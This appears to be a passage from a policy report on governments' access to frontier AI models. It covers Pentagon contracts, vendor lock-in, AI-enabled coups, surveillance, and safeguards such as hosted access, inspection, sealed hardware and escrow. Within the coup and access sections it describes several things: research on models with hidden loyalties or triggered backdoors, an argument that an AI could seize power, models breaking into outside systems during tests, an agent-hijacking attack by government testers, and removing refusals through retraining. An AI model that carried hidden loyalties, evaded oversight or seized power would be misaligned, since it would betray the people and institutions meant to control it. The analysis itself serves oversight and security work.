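A customer can avoid some of these costs if it can change the system itself. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the department wants rights to modify military AI systems "with or without" the contractor's participation, so that it can respond to new threats. Governments worried about relying on contractors to modify fighter aircraft long before they had the same worry about AI.

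In 2006 Britain was the largest foreign partner in the American F-35 programme. It had committed about $2 billion to the aircraft's development and planned to fly it from two new carriers. The F-35 uses software to combine sensor data, recognise threats and release weapons. Without access to that software, Britain might need American help to add a missile or respond to a new enemy radar, and the help might come slowly in a war that the US government disliked. In March 2006 the British procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the aircraft unless it received the technology to operate and upgrade them independently. British officials called this independence "operational sovereignty", and the press mostly described the demand as one for source code.

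That May, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the F-35 in a way that preserved its operational sovereignty. They didn't promise the source code or publish a list of what Britain would get. Drayson said in December that he had received the assurances he needed, and signed up to the next phase.

In November 2009 an American programme official told Reuters that no partner, including Britain, would get the source code. The United States would make the software changes and send the upgrades to everyone. The British defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage. Britain later set up a laboratory with Australia, where their staff prepare the files that tell the aircraft how to recognise particular radars and other threats. This ability matters a great deal in combat, but it doesn't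 let Britain rewrite the main program, and the laboratory is at an American air force base in Florida.

Britain still has to wait for others when it wants to add weapons to the aircraft. In 2025 its National Audit Office reported that two missiles Britain wanted, Meteor and Spear 3, would not be ready for use on it until the early 2030s. Source code alone might not have prevented the delay, because adding a missile also takes flight tests and specialist engineers. Drayson's threat to walk away was weaker than it sounded, since the alternatives would have meant changing the carriers or adapting another aircraft.

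The closest AI equivalent to the Florida laboratory would be fine-tuning a model through an interface the developer controls. The customer could teach the model about its own equipment but would still need the developer to keep the service running. An ally that received a copy of the model and the right to retrain it would have more independence than Britain got, even without source code. It would still depend on the developer for the next model, as Britain depends on the United States for the next upgrade.

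### What the 2025 contracts exchange

The department's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI also bring the companies into its planning. Biddle found an "information sharing" provision in all four, under which the companies inform the department's strategy and receive briefings on its missions and threats. CDAO's public announcement in July 2025 had said in general terms that the companies would come to understand national security needs better.

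This exchange is useful because an engineer who doesn't know what a tool is for will probably build a bad one. But it can also give a supplier an advantage. Suppose a company learns in a briefing that the navy has trouble tracking small boats. It can adapt a model to the problem, advise the navy to include such models in its strategy, and then bid to supply one. Even if the company is honest at every step, a rival outside the briefings would hear about the need months later. Competition among the four companies limits the advantage any one of them gains, but it doesn't protect a fifth company.

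Engineers who work inside the military, such as the cleared staff that OpenAI has promised for classified networks, have a more direct influence. An engineer who sits with analysts helps to choose which jobs to automate first and how to store the results. If the tools work only with one company's product, those choices make it harder for the military to switch to another company later. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that the contracts have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The papers support her point about close collaboration, but they are heavily redacted, and they are much better evidence of what the companies agreed to do than of whether their advice changed any decision.

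The companies also agreed to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict dangers that future models might create. The stated purpose in the contracts is to avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products, and that she wants independent assessments instead. Her objection is strong if the department relies on a company's forecast alone, because a company that expects to sell the next model has reasons to describe its dangers as manageable. But the department would struggle to forecast what an unreleased model will do without asking the people building it. It could use the companies' forecasts and have its own testers check them.

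It isn't clear whether this influence is undue. Both sides signed the provisions, and the department could have refused them, so the companies hid nothing from their customer. But the public learned the details only after 14 months and a lawsuit, so it couldn't object before the work began. The risk forecasts would become more troubling if the department lost the staff who could check them, because it would be relying on the companies to say which of their own products were safe. The department can also influence the companies, as in its disputed request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", which Biddle found in the same release.

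### Advisers, officers and lobbyists

The best-documented effect on policy came through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. Congress later wrote several of its recommendations into defence law, but it is much harder to know whether the commission recommended anything because its members' companies would profit. More spending on military AI would help those companies, but many officials with nothing to sell also wanted it. The commission published its reports, but it opened its records and meetings properly only after a privacy group sued and a federal judge ruled that the law required it to.

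Military commissions for technology executives are newer, and so far they are evidence only of an opportunity to influence the state. In June 2025 the US Army made four men lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it on technology: senior executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, and a former research chief of OpenAI. The Army said it would keep them away from projects that could benefit their companies. OpenAI won its $200 million agreement that same summer, but Anthropic, Google and xAI got agreements with the same ceiling and had nobody among the four, so the awards are poor evidence of favouritism. An adviser could still affect later purchases by persuading the Army that it needs the kind of product his employer makes.

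People who move from government to a company raise a similar problem. Paul Nakasone, who led both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, a few months after he retired. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million contract between the company and Cyber Command, which people can view in the federal database only if they log in. Nakasone presumably knows what the command needs and who makes its decisions. But Cyber Command would have had an obvious reason to try OpenAI's models even without him on the board. Showing that he influenced the contract would require evidence such as messages between him and the buyers, or a better offer from another company that they ignored. Secretly steering the contract would be a clear case of undue influence, but his former job and the later purchase don't establish that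 he did so.

Public records show how much companies spend on lobbying but little about what it achieves. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing while the White House worked with them on secret safety measures. The companies may well have something useful to contribute to those measures, but outsiders who can't read the proposals can't tell a safety rule from one that mainly protects the companies' contracts.

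Anthropic's two bans, by contrast, were open rather than undue influence, whatever one thinks of the bans themselves. They were openly agreed terms that the department knew about from the start, and Anthropic defended them in public. The department's reliance on Claude gave Anthropic more bargaining power than the contract's wording alone, and refusing the bans was difficult for a few months, but the department was able to refuse them and did.

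### Several suppliers and open-weight models

The department's main remedy was to sign up more companies. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on its classified networks. It promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the department). Michael said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake even apart from the quarrel with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind the others.

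In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the department, gave another argument for using a variety of models. People who can compare the models' answers learn that the systems work differently, which should make them less likely to trust any one blindly.

The eight companies do not offer eight interchangeable models, however. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here largely because they provide the computers that models run on. DefenseScoop could not establish in May whether all eight had permission to operate on the classified networks. If analysts reach every model through Maven, they can switch from OpenAI to Google quite easily but will find it much harder to leave Palantir, which connects the models. The department may therefore have reduced its dependence on model developers while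 keeping most of its dependence on Palantir.

Nvidia and Reflection offer a different kind of protection because they work on open-weight models, which a state can keep permanently and retrain without asking anyone. According to TechSpot, the department could inspect Nvidia's Nemotron models and modify them for particular defence uses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that openness improves security, though his company also sells the chips needed to run the models. An ally could also download the models and so avoid some of the trouble that Britain had with the F-35.

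The main drawback is quality. The estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months includes Chinese models, which the department is unlikely to use for secret work. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reported that Michael has described open models as a way to provide an "American alternative" to China's, so he evidently thinks America has catching up to do. Reflection had not released any model when it signed. Nvidia is one of Reflection's investors, according to To Vima, so the two companies are less independent of each other than a list of suppliers suggests. Either company could also keep its next model closed, which would leave the department with a copy of an older model.

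### Whether several suppliers weaken usage limits

A second supplier helps the state most if its model is already approved and connected. Suppose this raises the value of the state's fallback in the bargaining example to 85. The first developer's price drops to 12.5, and the costliest limit the state would accept drops to 5, from 50 when it was locked in. Measures that free the state from a supplier therefore also remove most of that supplier's power to insist on terms.

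The May agreements fit this prediction fairly well, although their full terms are not public. All eight companies agreed to "lawful operational use". To Vima, in a Greek version of a Wall Street Journal report, presents the deals as a sign of how far Silicon Valley has accepted terms that Anthropic refused. But some limits survived. A person familiar with one company's agreement told Newsmax that it calls for human oversight of missions in which AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. OpenAI says it obtained similar assurances.

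These limits probably do little to restrict the department. A promise to respect constitutional rights adds little to a promise to obey the law. The clause on human oversight could matter more, depending on whether a person must approve each strike or only supervise the mission. Several of the companies have also said that the military will not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department says it has no intention of doing either and that companies should trust it. If it changed its mind, a company that objected would be in a weaker position than Anthropic was, because the department would have other models ready.

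The companies could regain some power if they all insisted on the same limit. But each has a strong reason to give in first, because it could then win the others' work. Competition law might also stop them from agreeing on terms in private. Open-weight models further weaken a common limit, because the department could use Nemotron instead if it was good enough for the job.

Limits on military AI would then have to come mainly from Congress and the courts, where the department's supporters say they belong, but neither can do much about uses it doesn't know about. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, from Senator Warren's office (July 2026), questioned how the department informs Congress and the public about its use of the tools from the May agreements. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* concludes that the military has adopted AI with minimal transparency and little legislative oversight.

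## What a government could do with an unrestricted copy

When a government has to ask a company for AI, somebody outside the government knows what it asked for. The public heard about the two uses Anthropic refused because the department needed the company's agreement and didn't get it. A department with an unrestricted copy, meaning weights on its own machines, the right to retrain them and no duty to report to anyone, would not have needed to ask. Part of the objection to handing over such a copy is that the company can no longer refuse, and that the government may also need fewer people outside the deal who could refuse, such as analysts, police officers and soldiers.

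### Why seizing power takes other people's help

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving it. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down, and it ended after about six hours.

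Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove the check that comes from a ruler's need for other people's cooperation, even in an established democracy. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse, resign, leak or strike. An AI system doing the same job would do none of these things unless somebody trained it to. The paper is about systems much more capable than today's, which would beat the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers.

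Leaders could replace their staff with AI that obeys them alone, which the paper calls singular loyalty. Someone could also build AI that appears to serve an institution but secretly serves one person, or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's. These dangers reinforce one another. For example, a president with an exceptionally good AI adviser could ask it which military systems would obey an illegal order, without asking any generals.

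A coup can happen even if nobody planned one at the start. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry because war seems close. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him, and the designers also train them to obey the law. Nobody specifies which takes priority if the two conflict, so the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations.

### How much of this AI can do now

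Some coups have been carried out by very few people. According to Davidson and colleagues, 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey in 1967, and only ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. The plotters mainly needed everyone else to stay out of it, so a plotter with AI wouldn't have to automate a whole army. But a few dozen soldiers can already attempt a coup without AI, and in mature democracies they almost never do, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

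The claim that AI could replace these people is already partly true for desk work. Military analysts use models to sift data, and models have become much better at breaking into computers since the paper appeared in April 2025. The claim is less true for physical work. Drones do much of the killing in Ukraine, but people build, launch and supply them, and no army has robots that could take over a parliament and hold it for a week. Replacing office staff would also be slow and hard to hide. The Department of Defense needed more than seven months to replace one model with others, while its staff complained to reporters.

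Forecasts of when this will change vary a lot. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could be one or two years away. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, gives such AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, although he thinks Amodei takes the dangers too lightly.

Singular loyalty requires more than removing a model's refusals, which anyone who holds the weights can do with further training. A plotter also needs the model to do what he wants during a coup, when orders conflict and much of the information is false. Developers can't yet guarantee that kind of reliability in their own models, some of which broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argued that a plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it, so his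 attempt would make it very easy for the AI to seize power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes a reckless one more dangerous, because his coup could end with the AI in power.

A copy is also useless without computers to run it. Somebody has to pay for a data centre and power it, so many people would know that the data centre existed, though perhaps not what it was used for.

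### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues worry more about secret loyalties inside companies than inside governments. A chief executive could tell the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, and each generation would pass it on until a version reached the armed forces. Researchers have already made models that hide an aim until they see a particular trigger, but the trigger only sets off behaviour that somebody chose in advance. A secretly loyal model would have to serve its master in situations nobody had foreseen, and Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this would be very difficult to arrange without anyone noticing.

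The paper also cites an experiment in which auditors searched a model for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into it. Those with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. This gives some support to the department's fear of a poisoned model, and it is a reason to give government inspectors more than chat access, though not a permanent copy. If an agency can retrain its own copy, one of its officials could add a hidden loyalty to a version that the developer never sees.

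If the model given to the state is also on sale to the public, opposition parties and newspapers can use it too, and the state's only advantage is having a version without safeguards. A model the developer had not released would give the state a bigger advantage, but open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so at the present pace that advantage would soon shrink.

AI progress may speed up. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years do now. Three years separated GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, from ChatGPT. A four-month lead could then be decisive. But this is one researcher's forecast about an event that has not happened, and a model delivered before the acceleration would soon be out of date.

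### Lawful data and cheap analysis

A government could do plenty of harm with today's models, even without robots. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) explains one reason by distinguishing surveillance from spying. A private detective who puts you under surveillance reports where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought, while one who spies on you reports what you said. Before the internet, surveillance was slow and expensive because somebody had to follow you. Phones and payment cards now do most of this automatically, but until recently a person still had to make sense of the records. According to the American magazine The Argument, data collection had largely outpaced the ability to interpret it, and AI can do the analysis.

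Suppose an agency already lawfully holds enough data to describe the views, friends and habits of 250 million adults. If an analyst needs four hours for each person, the job takes a billion hours, or roughly 556,000 analysts working for a year. East Germany's secret police, with many fewer people to watch, had about 91,000 full-time staff. A legislature would notice the hiring of half a million analysts. If a model can do the work for 50 cents a person, the total is $125 million, less than the ceiling of just one of the 2025 defence agreements. The agency would then have a file on every adult without collecting new data or needing a new law.

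In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei named four tools that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda that lasts for years, and AI advisers on strategy. He thinks a democracy must never use mass surveillance or mass propaganda against its own people, but he doesn't completely rule out the other two. He accepts that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, already makes mass surveillance illegal in the United States, but he worries that AI could advance faster than the law.

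In his emails to the department, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in August, he raised a more practical concern, that Claude could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Even in an agency where everyone means well, an analyst might ask an AI agent to find everyone connected with a suspected smuggler, and the agent could follow a phone number to the suspect's dentist and then summarise information about the dentist's other patients.

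Mistakes also become more harmful when an agency can search everyone. In a country with 250 million adults, a model that wrongly flags one person in a thousand would put 250,000 innocent adults on a list. Governments also often have powers that they use lightly because they lack staff. A tax office that can examine one return in 200 has to choose its cases carefully. With AI, it could examine every donor to the opposition, and each examination would be legal.

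Analysing bulk data is not always wrong, since the same tools can also find a real spy or clear an innocent suspect. The dispute is about who sets the limits. Dorf argues in *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies* that both refused uses may already be unlawful, but that Anthropic still had sound reasons to want explicit contract terms. The history of American phone records supports him. From 2006 a secret court approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of records of Americans' calls, which the public learned about from a leak in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the programme, and Congress replaced it with a narrower one. A promise to do only what was lawful would not have stopped the programme during those nine years.

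### The case for trusting elected governments

When Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic, he said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. Judge Lin thought Hegseth's penalties went too far, but the principle deserves a better defence than Hegseth gave it.

A handful of companies make the leading models. If they all refused the same use, a few boards would decide a question of national policy for everyone, including voters who disagree. People who liked Amodei's two limits might not like the next chief executive's. For example, he could refuse to let the state use AI to enforce environmental law, and they could not vote him out.

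The coup argument also counts against letting a company hold the only copy and answer to nobody. Davidson and colleagues list the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, along with heads of state and military officials. In his own essay, Amodei imagines "a dictator or rogue corporate actor" in control of a very powerful AI.

Companies may also watch people. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports claims by The American Prospect that Anthropic plans to track activists who oppose advanced AI. The evidence it describes is a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist. This is weak evidence of a predictive surveillance system, because a company that receives threats has ordinary reasons to hire one. But if the claim were true, people would have less protection than they have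 against government surveillance, because the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't restrain private companies.

An opinion piece on Common Dreams calls for Congress to act, questioning whether Americans want their fundamental rights to depend on companies' terms of service. It cites a poll in which 76% opposed letting the government force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for surveilling citizens. An advocacy group released the poll, and few people would support anything described in those words. Respondents could also oppose a forced handover without wanting companies to write the rules.

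Still, refusing gives a supplier little power when the state can turn to a rival, as the department turned to OpenAI. Anthropic's refusal mainly started a public argument, which gave voters and Congress a chance to take a side. People who defend state control on the grounds that the government is elected should want voters to know what the state is doing, and a secret, unrestricted copy makes that harder.

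Defenders of access also fear that the country will fall behind its rivals. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so Beijing can probably get what it wants from Chinese developers. An American government that couldn't use American models would be at a disadvantage. Amodei (2026) agrees in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, and says that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks. In the same statement, he called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", as Common Dreams reported.

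Competition with China is a reason to keep debating the ban on autonomous weapons, but it is hardly a reason to drop the ban on surveillance. An army whose weapons need no human approval might shoot faster than one whose weapons do, so a ban on autonomous weapons could lead to more deaths in a war. A rival gains no such advantage over American forces by watching its own citizens.

### Which office holds the copy

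The danger of an unrestricted copy depends on which government office holds it, because offices have very different powers. An 1878 law generally keeps the US Army out of domestic policing, so a copy that plans the Army's fuel deliveries is less alarming than one held by a police force that can arrest people. A copy at a testing office is also less alarming, because the office has no soldiers or prisons. The most worrying holder would probably be a leader's own staff, because so few people would stand between the model and the leader's wishes.

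Davidson and colleagues want several bodies, including the legislature and all the main parties, to have access to the most useful capabilities so that they can check one another. Giving each body a copy of the weights would create more places to steal them from. The bodies could instead share access to a model without each holding the weights, but whoever ran the servers could then cut the others off.

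Overseers have trouble finding out what a secret office does. Members of Congress with access to classified briefings usually can't tell voters what they hear. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence told a Senate committee that the National Security Agency did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Some senators knew this was false but could not say so. Courts can't act until somebody brings a case, and that same year the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't show that the government was watching them. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, can read secret records without waiting for a lawsuit. But President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, including the one at the Department of Defense.

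AI could in principle make an inspector's work easier. An inspector can't replay every conversation between two analysts but can search every prompt they typed, provided the system logs prompts and nobody deletes the logs. A delivered copy weakens this advantage because the office that holds it can install the model again on a machine that keeps no logs, and the inspector would have to know about that second machine to check it.

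### Foreign states and states without independent courts

The Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware to governments on condition that they use it only against terrorism and serious crime. Researchers later found traces of it on the phones of journalists, activists and opposition politicians in several countries. NSO said it had cut off some customers for misuse. It could do that because its customers needed its continuing support, whereas a government with a copy of a model's weights could keep using the model without the developer.

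In a state without independent courts, a developer can't enforce its contract, and an official who reveals a breach may go to prison. The ruler already has power and could use AI to keep it with fewer supporters, for instance by replacing officers and informants who might turn against him. A developer has little reason to trust such a government's promise of good conduct, so the case for giving it an unrestricted copy is weak.

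A friendly democracy is a harder case, because its courts may be as independent as America's and it has the same legitimate need for defence. But a permanent copy passes to every later government. Davidson and colleagues list Venezuela, Hungary and Poland among fairly mature democracies whose leaders have weakened the checks on their own power. A developer that trusts today's ministers would still have to consider what their successors might do with the model, though this matters less if the model is obsolete by then.

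### How rival states might respond

The United States and Britain shared atomic research under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Congress ended most of this sharing in 1946, and within six months Britain decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The Soviet Union, which the agreement had left out, used spies to speed up its programme and tested a bomb in 1949.

An exclusive deal between the US government and a leading AI developer could push other states to secure models of their own. Allies might pay for their own models, or download open ones, so that Washington could not cut them off. Rivals might demand copies from their own companies, which would spread the dangers of unrestricted copies to more countries. Rivals would also have more reason to spy on the developer and on the government office that held its weights.

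The developer could also lose foreign customers. After the 2013 leak about American surveillance, the German government decided not to renew a contract with the US telecoms company Verizon. A developer that gives its own government a secret copy may have trouble persuading a German ministry that its hosted service is independent.

A rival's most dangerous response would be to attack. If it believed that an exclusive model would soon give the United States a decisive military advantage, it might sabotage the data centre while it still could. Powell found this logic behind preventive wars. The rival would have to guess what the model was doing, and military planners often assume the worst.

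Other states' reactions should depend on how much the deal changes the balance of power. A government copy of a model that anyone can buy changes it very little, especially if Chinese models are only a few months behind. Giving the government sole use of an unreleased model would be much more provocative, particularly if the developer also stopped selling its best models abroad.

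## Access arrangements that reduce these risks

A government that asks for a model's weights may want to use the model, check that it is safe, or make sure it cannot lose access. It can do most of this without owning a permanent copy. The developer can run the model for the government, let inspectors examine it, or leave a copy with a third party who will release it only in an emergency. These arrangements all have weaknesses, and they protect a developer less against a state than against a company, because a state can search buildings, pressure staff and change its own laws.

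### Hosted access in a classified cloud

The developer, or a cloud firm acting for it, installs the model in a data centre that the state has approved for secret work. Officials send prompts over a closed network and get answers back, but they can't log in to the servers that hold the weights. The state has no copy to fall back on, so the developer keeps its bargaining power.

How well an access arrangement protects the weights depends on who has administrator rights, as the contrast between Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements with the Department of Defense suggests. A careful contract would name everyone who can log in to the servers and require one person from each side to approve any copying of the weights. Encrypting the stored weights also helps, but the key has to be on the machine while the model runs, and the state may be able to get it because its guards control the building.

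Hosting leaves the state dependent on the developer, which could stop the service during a war. The contract could require 12 months' notice before a shutdown, longer than the department needed to replace Claude. But the developer's home government could still order it to stop immediately, as the US government ordered Anthropic to do in June.

### Inspection without a copy

Britain has tried inspecting telecoms equipment without having the technology transferred to it. In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government, which wanted to manage the risk of using Huawei's equipment in important networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 the head of the government's cyber security agency chaired a board that oversaw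 the centre, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

Britain and Huawei managed to agree on where to keep the company's source code. In 2018 the evaluation centre moved into a building that British security teams considered secure enough and that Huawei's headquarters approved for holding all of it. That year 38 staff evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and weak cryptography. Britain's cyber security agency did not think the Chinese state had caused them.

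The staff could not confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks. Engineers use build tools to turn source code into a binary, a program that a machine can run. The centre tried to repeat Huawei's builds and compare the results, but the company's build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same code. One product passed the test, but no British operator could install that version.

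A year later the centre had matched source code to binaries for eight builds, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. Each match still required a special project, and the agency doubted that Huawei would keep it up. In both years the board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported more progress on matching, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

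Huawei did not always fix the faults that the centre found. It rejected the centre's 2016 report on Huawei's build process, and later work showed that the problems existed across its products. In 2019 it repaired some critical vulnerabilities but introduced another major flaw while doing so. That year the centre delayed giving Huawei the full details of one flaw so that Britain could protect its networks first. A developer that admits state inspectors should expect similar delays, and an intelligence agency might want to exploit a flaw as well as defend against it.

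The United States disrupted the arrangement. In 2019 it put Huawei's British subsidiary, and therefore the centre, on a trade blacklist, which delayed some of the centre's testing equipment. In July 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, largely because new US sanctions had made the company's future products harder to assess.

Since January 2003, Microsoft has run a broader but less public programme that offers governments controlled access to the Windows source code (Microsoft, 2003). Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003) reports that NATO and a Russian communications agency were among the first to sign, and that countries under US trade embargoes could not join. The programme is free and has more than 70 member agencies from over 40 countries and international organisations, according to Microsoft's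 *Program Overview*.

Agencies can search the code through Microsoft's read-only web portal, which also covers products such as Office and Exchange Server. Most must use the portal before they can visit one of the secure sites described in Microsoft's *Transparency Centers*, which have more advanced analysis tools. Agencies can find out how a feature works or check a suspected vulnerability. But reading the code in the portal doesn't prove that the copy of Windows on a ministry's computers was built from it. Microsoft's arrangement also has no public board like Huawei's, so outsiders can't tell how much the agencies have found.

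The programme has lasted more than 20 years, so a company can evidently stay in business while showing valuable code to governments that distrust one another. Handing out copies is riskier. In February 2004, part of the Windows 2000 source code appeared online, and press reports traced it to a partner company that had a licensed copy.

Government testers have also found serious faults in AI products without owning them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US testing office, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that at first looked useless to an attacker. When the testers combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time and could give an outsider control of the computers the agent was using in that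 session. OpenAI chose to publish this example, so it may be more flattering than most, but it is good evidence that useful testing doesn't require transferring the weights.

### Why reading code reveals less about a neural network

The source code of an ordinary program contains its rules. If a router opens a back door when it receives a secret password, some part of the code has to check for that password, and a patient reviewer may find it. The source code of a language model mostly tells a computer to multiply and add long lists of numbers. Two models with the same code but different weights can behave differently. One might refuse to write attack software while the other writes it, and nobody can yet predict what a model will do by reading a trillion weights.

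Weights do avoid one of the problems at Banbury. An inspector can compute a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes, and officials can later check that the file on their servers has the same one. They would also have to fingerprint the filters, standing instructions and other software around the model, since changing any of these can alter its answers.

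But a matching hash proves only that the file is the same, so inspectors still have to test what the model does. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that test results are informative about settings the testers didn't try. In the same article, Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, says more things can distort the results when testers evaluate a whole system, or several agents working together, rather than a single model. Inspectors can learn more if they see the training data and fine-tune a test version, so an inspection agreement should allow both. Even then, inspectors probably can't honestly offer more than the limited assurance that the Huawei board gave.

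### Sealed hardware

A developer might let a state run a model on its own machines without letting it read the weights. Chip makers call the technique confidential computing, and it works in four steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the state's data centre.
2. The processor there sends the developer's key server a report of exactly which software it is running, signed with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
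3. If the report matches an approved list, the server sends back the decryption key.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in a protected area that the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read.

If the key expires every 30 days, the developer also has an off switch.

Nvidia has offered a mode of this kind on its leading AI chips since the H100 generation, and in June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for running models this way. The mode protects well against a hacker or dishonest administrator who can only use software, but much less well against someone who can open the machine. A state that keeps the machine in its own building can open it and work on it for as long as it likes.

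In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere demonstrated this weakness with an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret signing keys from Intel processors and used them to fake the reports that Nvidia's confidential mode relied on. AMD's processors were also vulnerable. Neither Intel nor AMD claims to protect against physical attacks of this kind.

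Research published in 2026 has not produced a design for the tamper-resistant module in the survey by Gekker and colleagues. Banks already keep payment keys in boxes that erase the keys if someone breaks in. But a box for a large model would have to hold many chips that run very hot, along with cooling, fast cables and some way to make repairs, and every opening would give an attacker a possible way in.

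Even perfect sealed hardware would not stop a state from collecting the model's answers and using them to train another model (distillation). The hardware may also hide the state's prompts from the developer, which makes misuse harder to notice. For now, sealed hardware suits a contractor's site, or an ally that would be embarrassed to be caught opening it, but it isn't enough protection against a capable state that wants the weights.

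### Escrow, divided keys and timed copies

A state that worries mainly about losing access to the model can accept escrow. The developer leaves an encrypted copy with a third party, the escrow agent, which releases it only if a stated event occurs, such as the developer's bankruptcy. Software customers have used escrow for decades. The developer must deposit each new version, and somebody should test the deposit every year by running it, since the weights are useless without the accompanying software and instructions.

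In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds a copy and releases it to the state only if a specified event occurs, such as the supplier's failure. This reduces the state's dependence without giving it a copy at the start, but it works badly if the state can cause that event. A customer that withholds payments, as the Justice Department did before Inslaw's bankruptcy, might contribute to the supplier's failure. The contract should therefore say that a failure to which the state contributed does not trigger release, and someone other than the state should decide whether it contributed. The escrow agent's location also matters, because a government can order a firm in its own territory to hand over the copy whatever the contract says.

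If the developer divides the key among several holders, pressuring one of them isn't enough to get it. A method from 1979 does this with simple geometry. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer draws a line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step, reaching 10, 13 and 16. Each of three holders gets one of these three points as a share. Any two holders can draw the line and trace it back to 7, but one holder alone can't, because lines with many different starting heights pass through a single point. To require three holders to agree, the developer uses a curve instead of a line. Real systems use huge numbers and a form of arithmetic in which too few shares reveal nothing about the key.

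If each of five holders has a 5% chance of giving in to pressure, and any three can rebuild the key, the chance that at least three give in is about 0.12%. This assumes that the holders give in independently, but a great power could pressure them all at once or influence several of them through one government. Dividing the key protects the file only until the holders rebuild it, because the state can then copy the decrypted weights.

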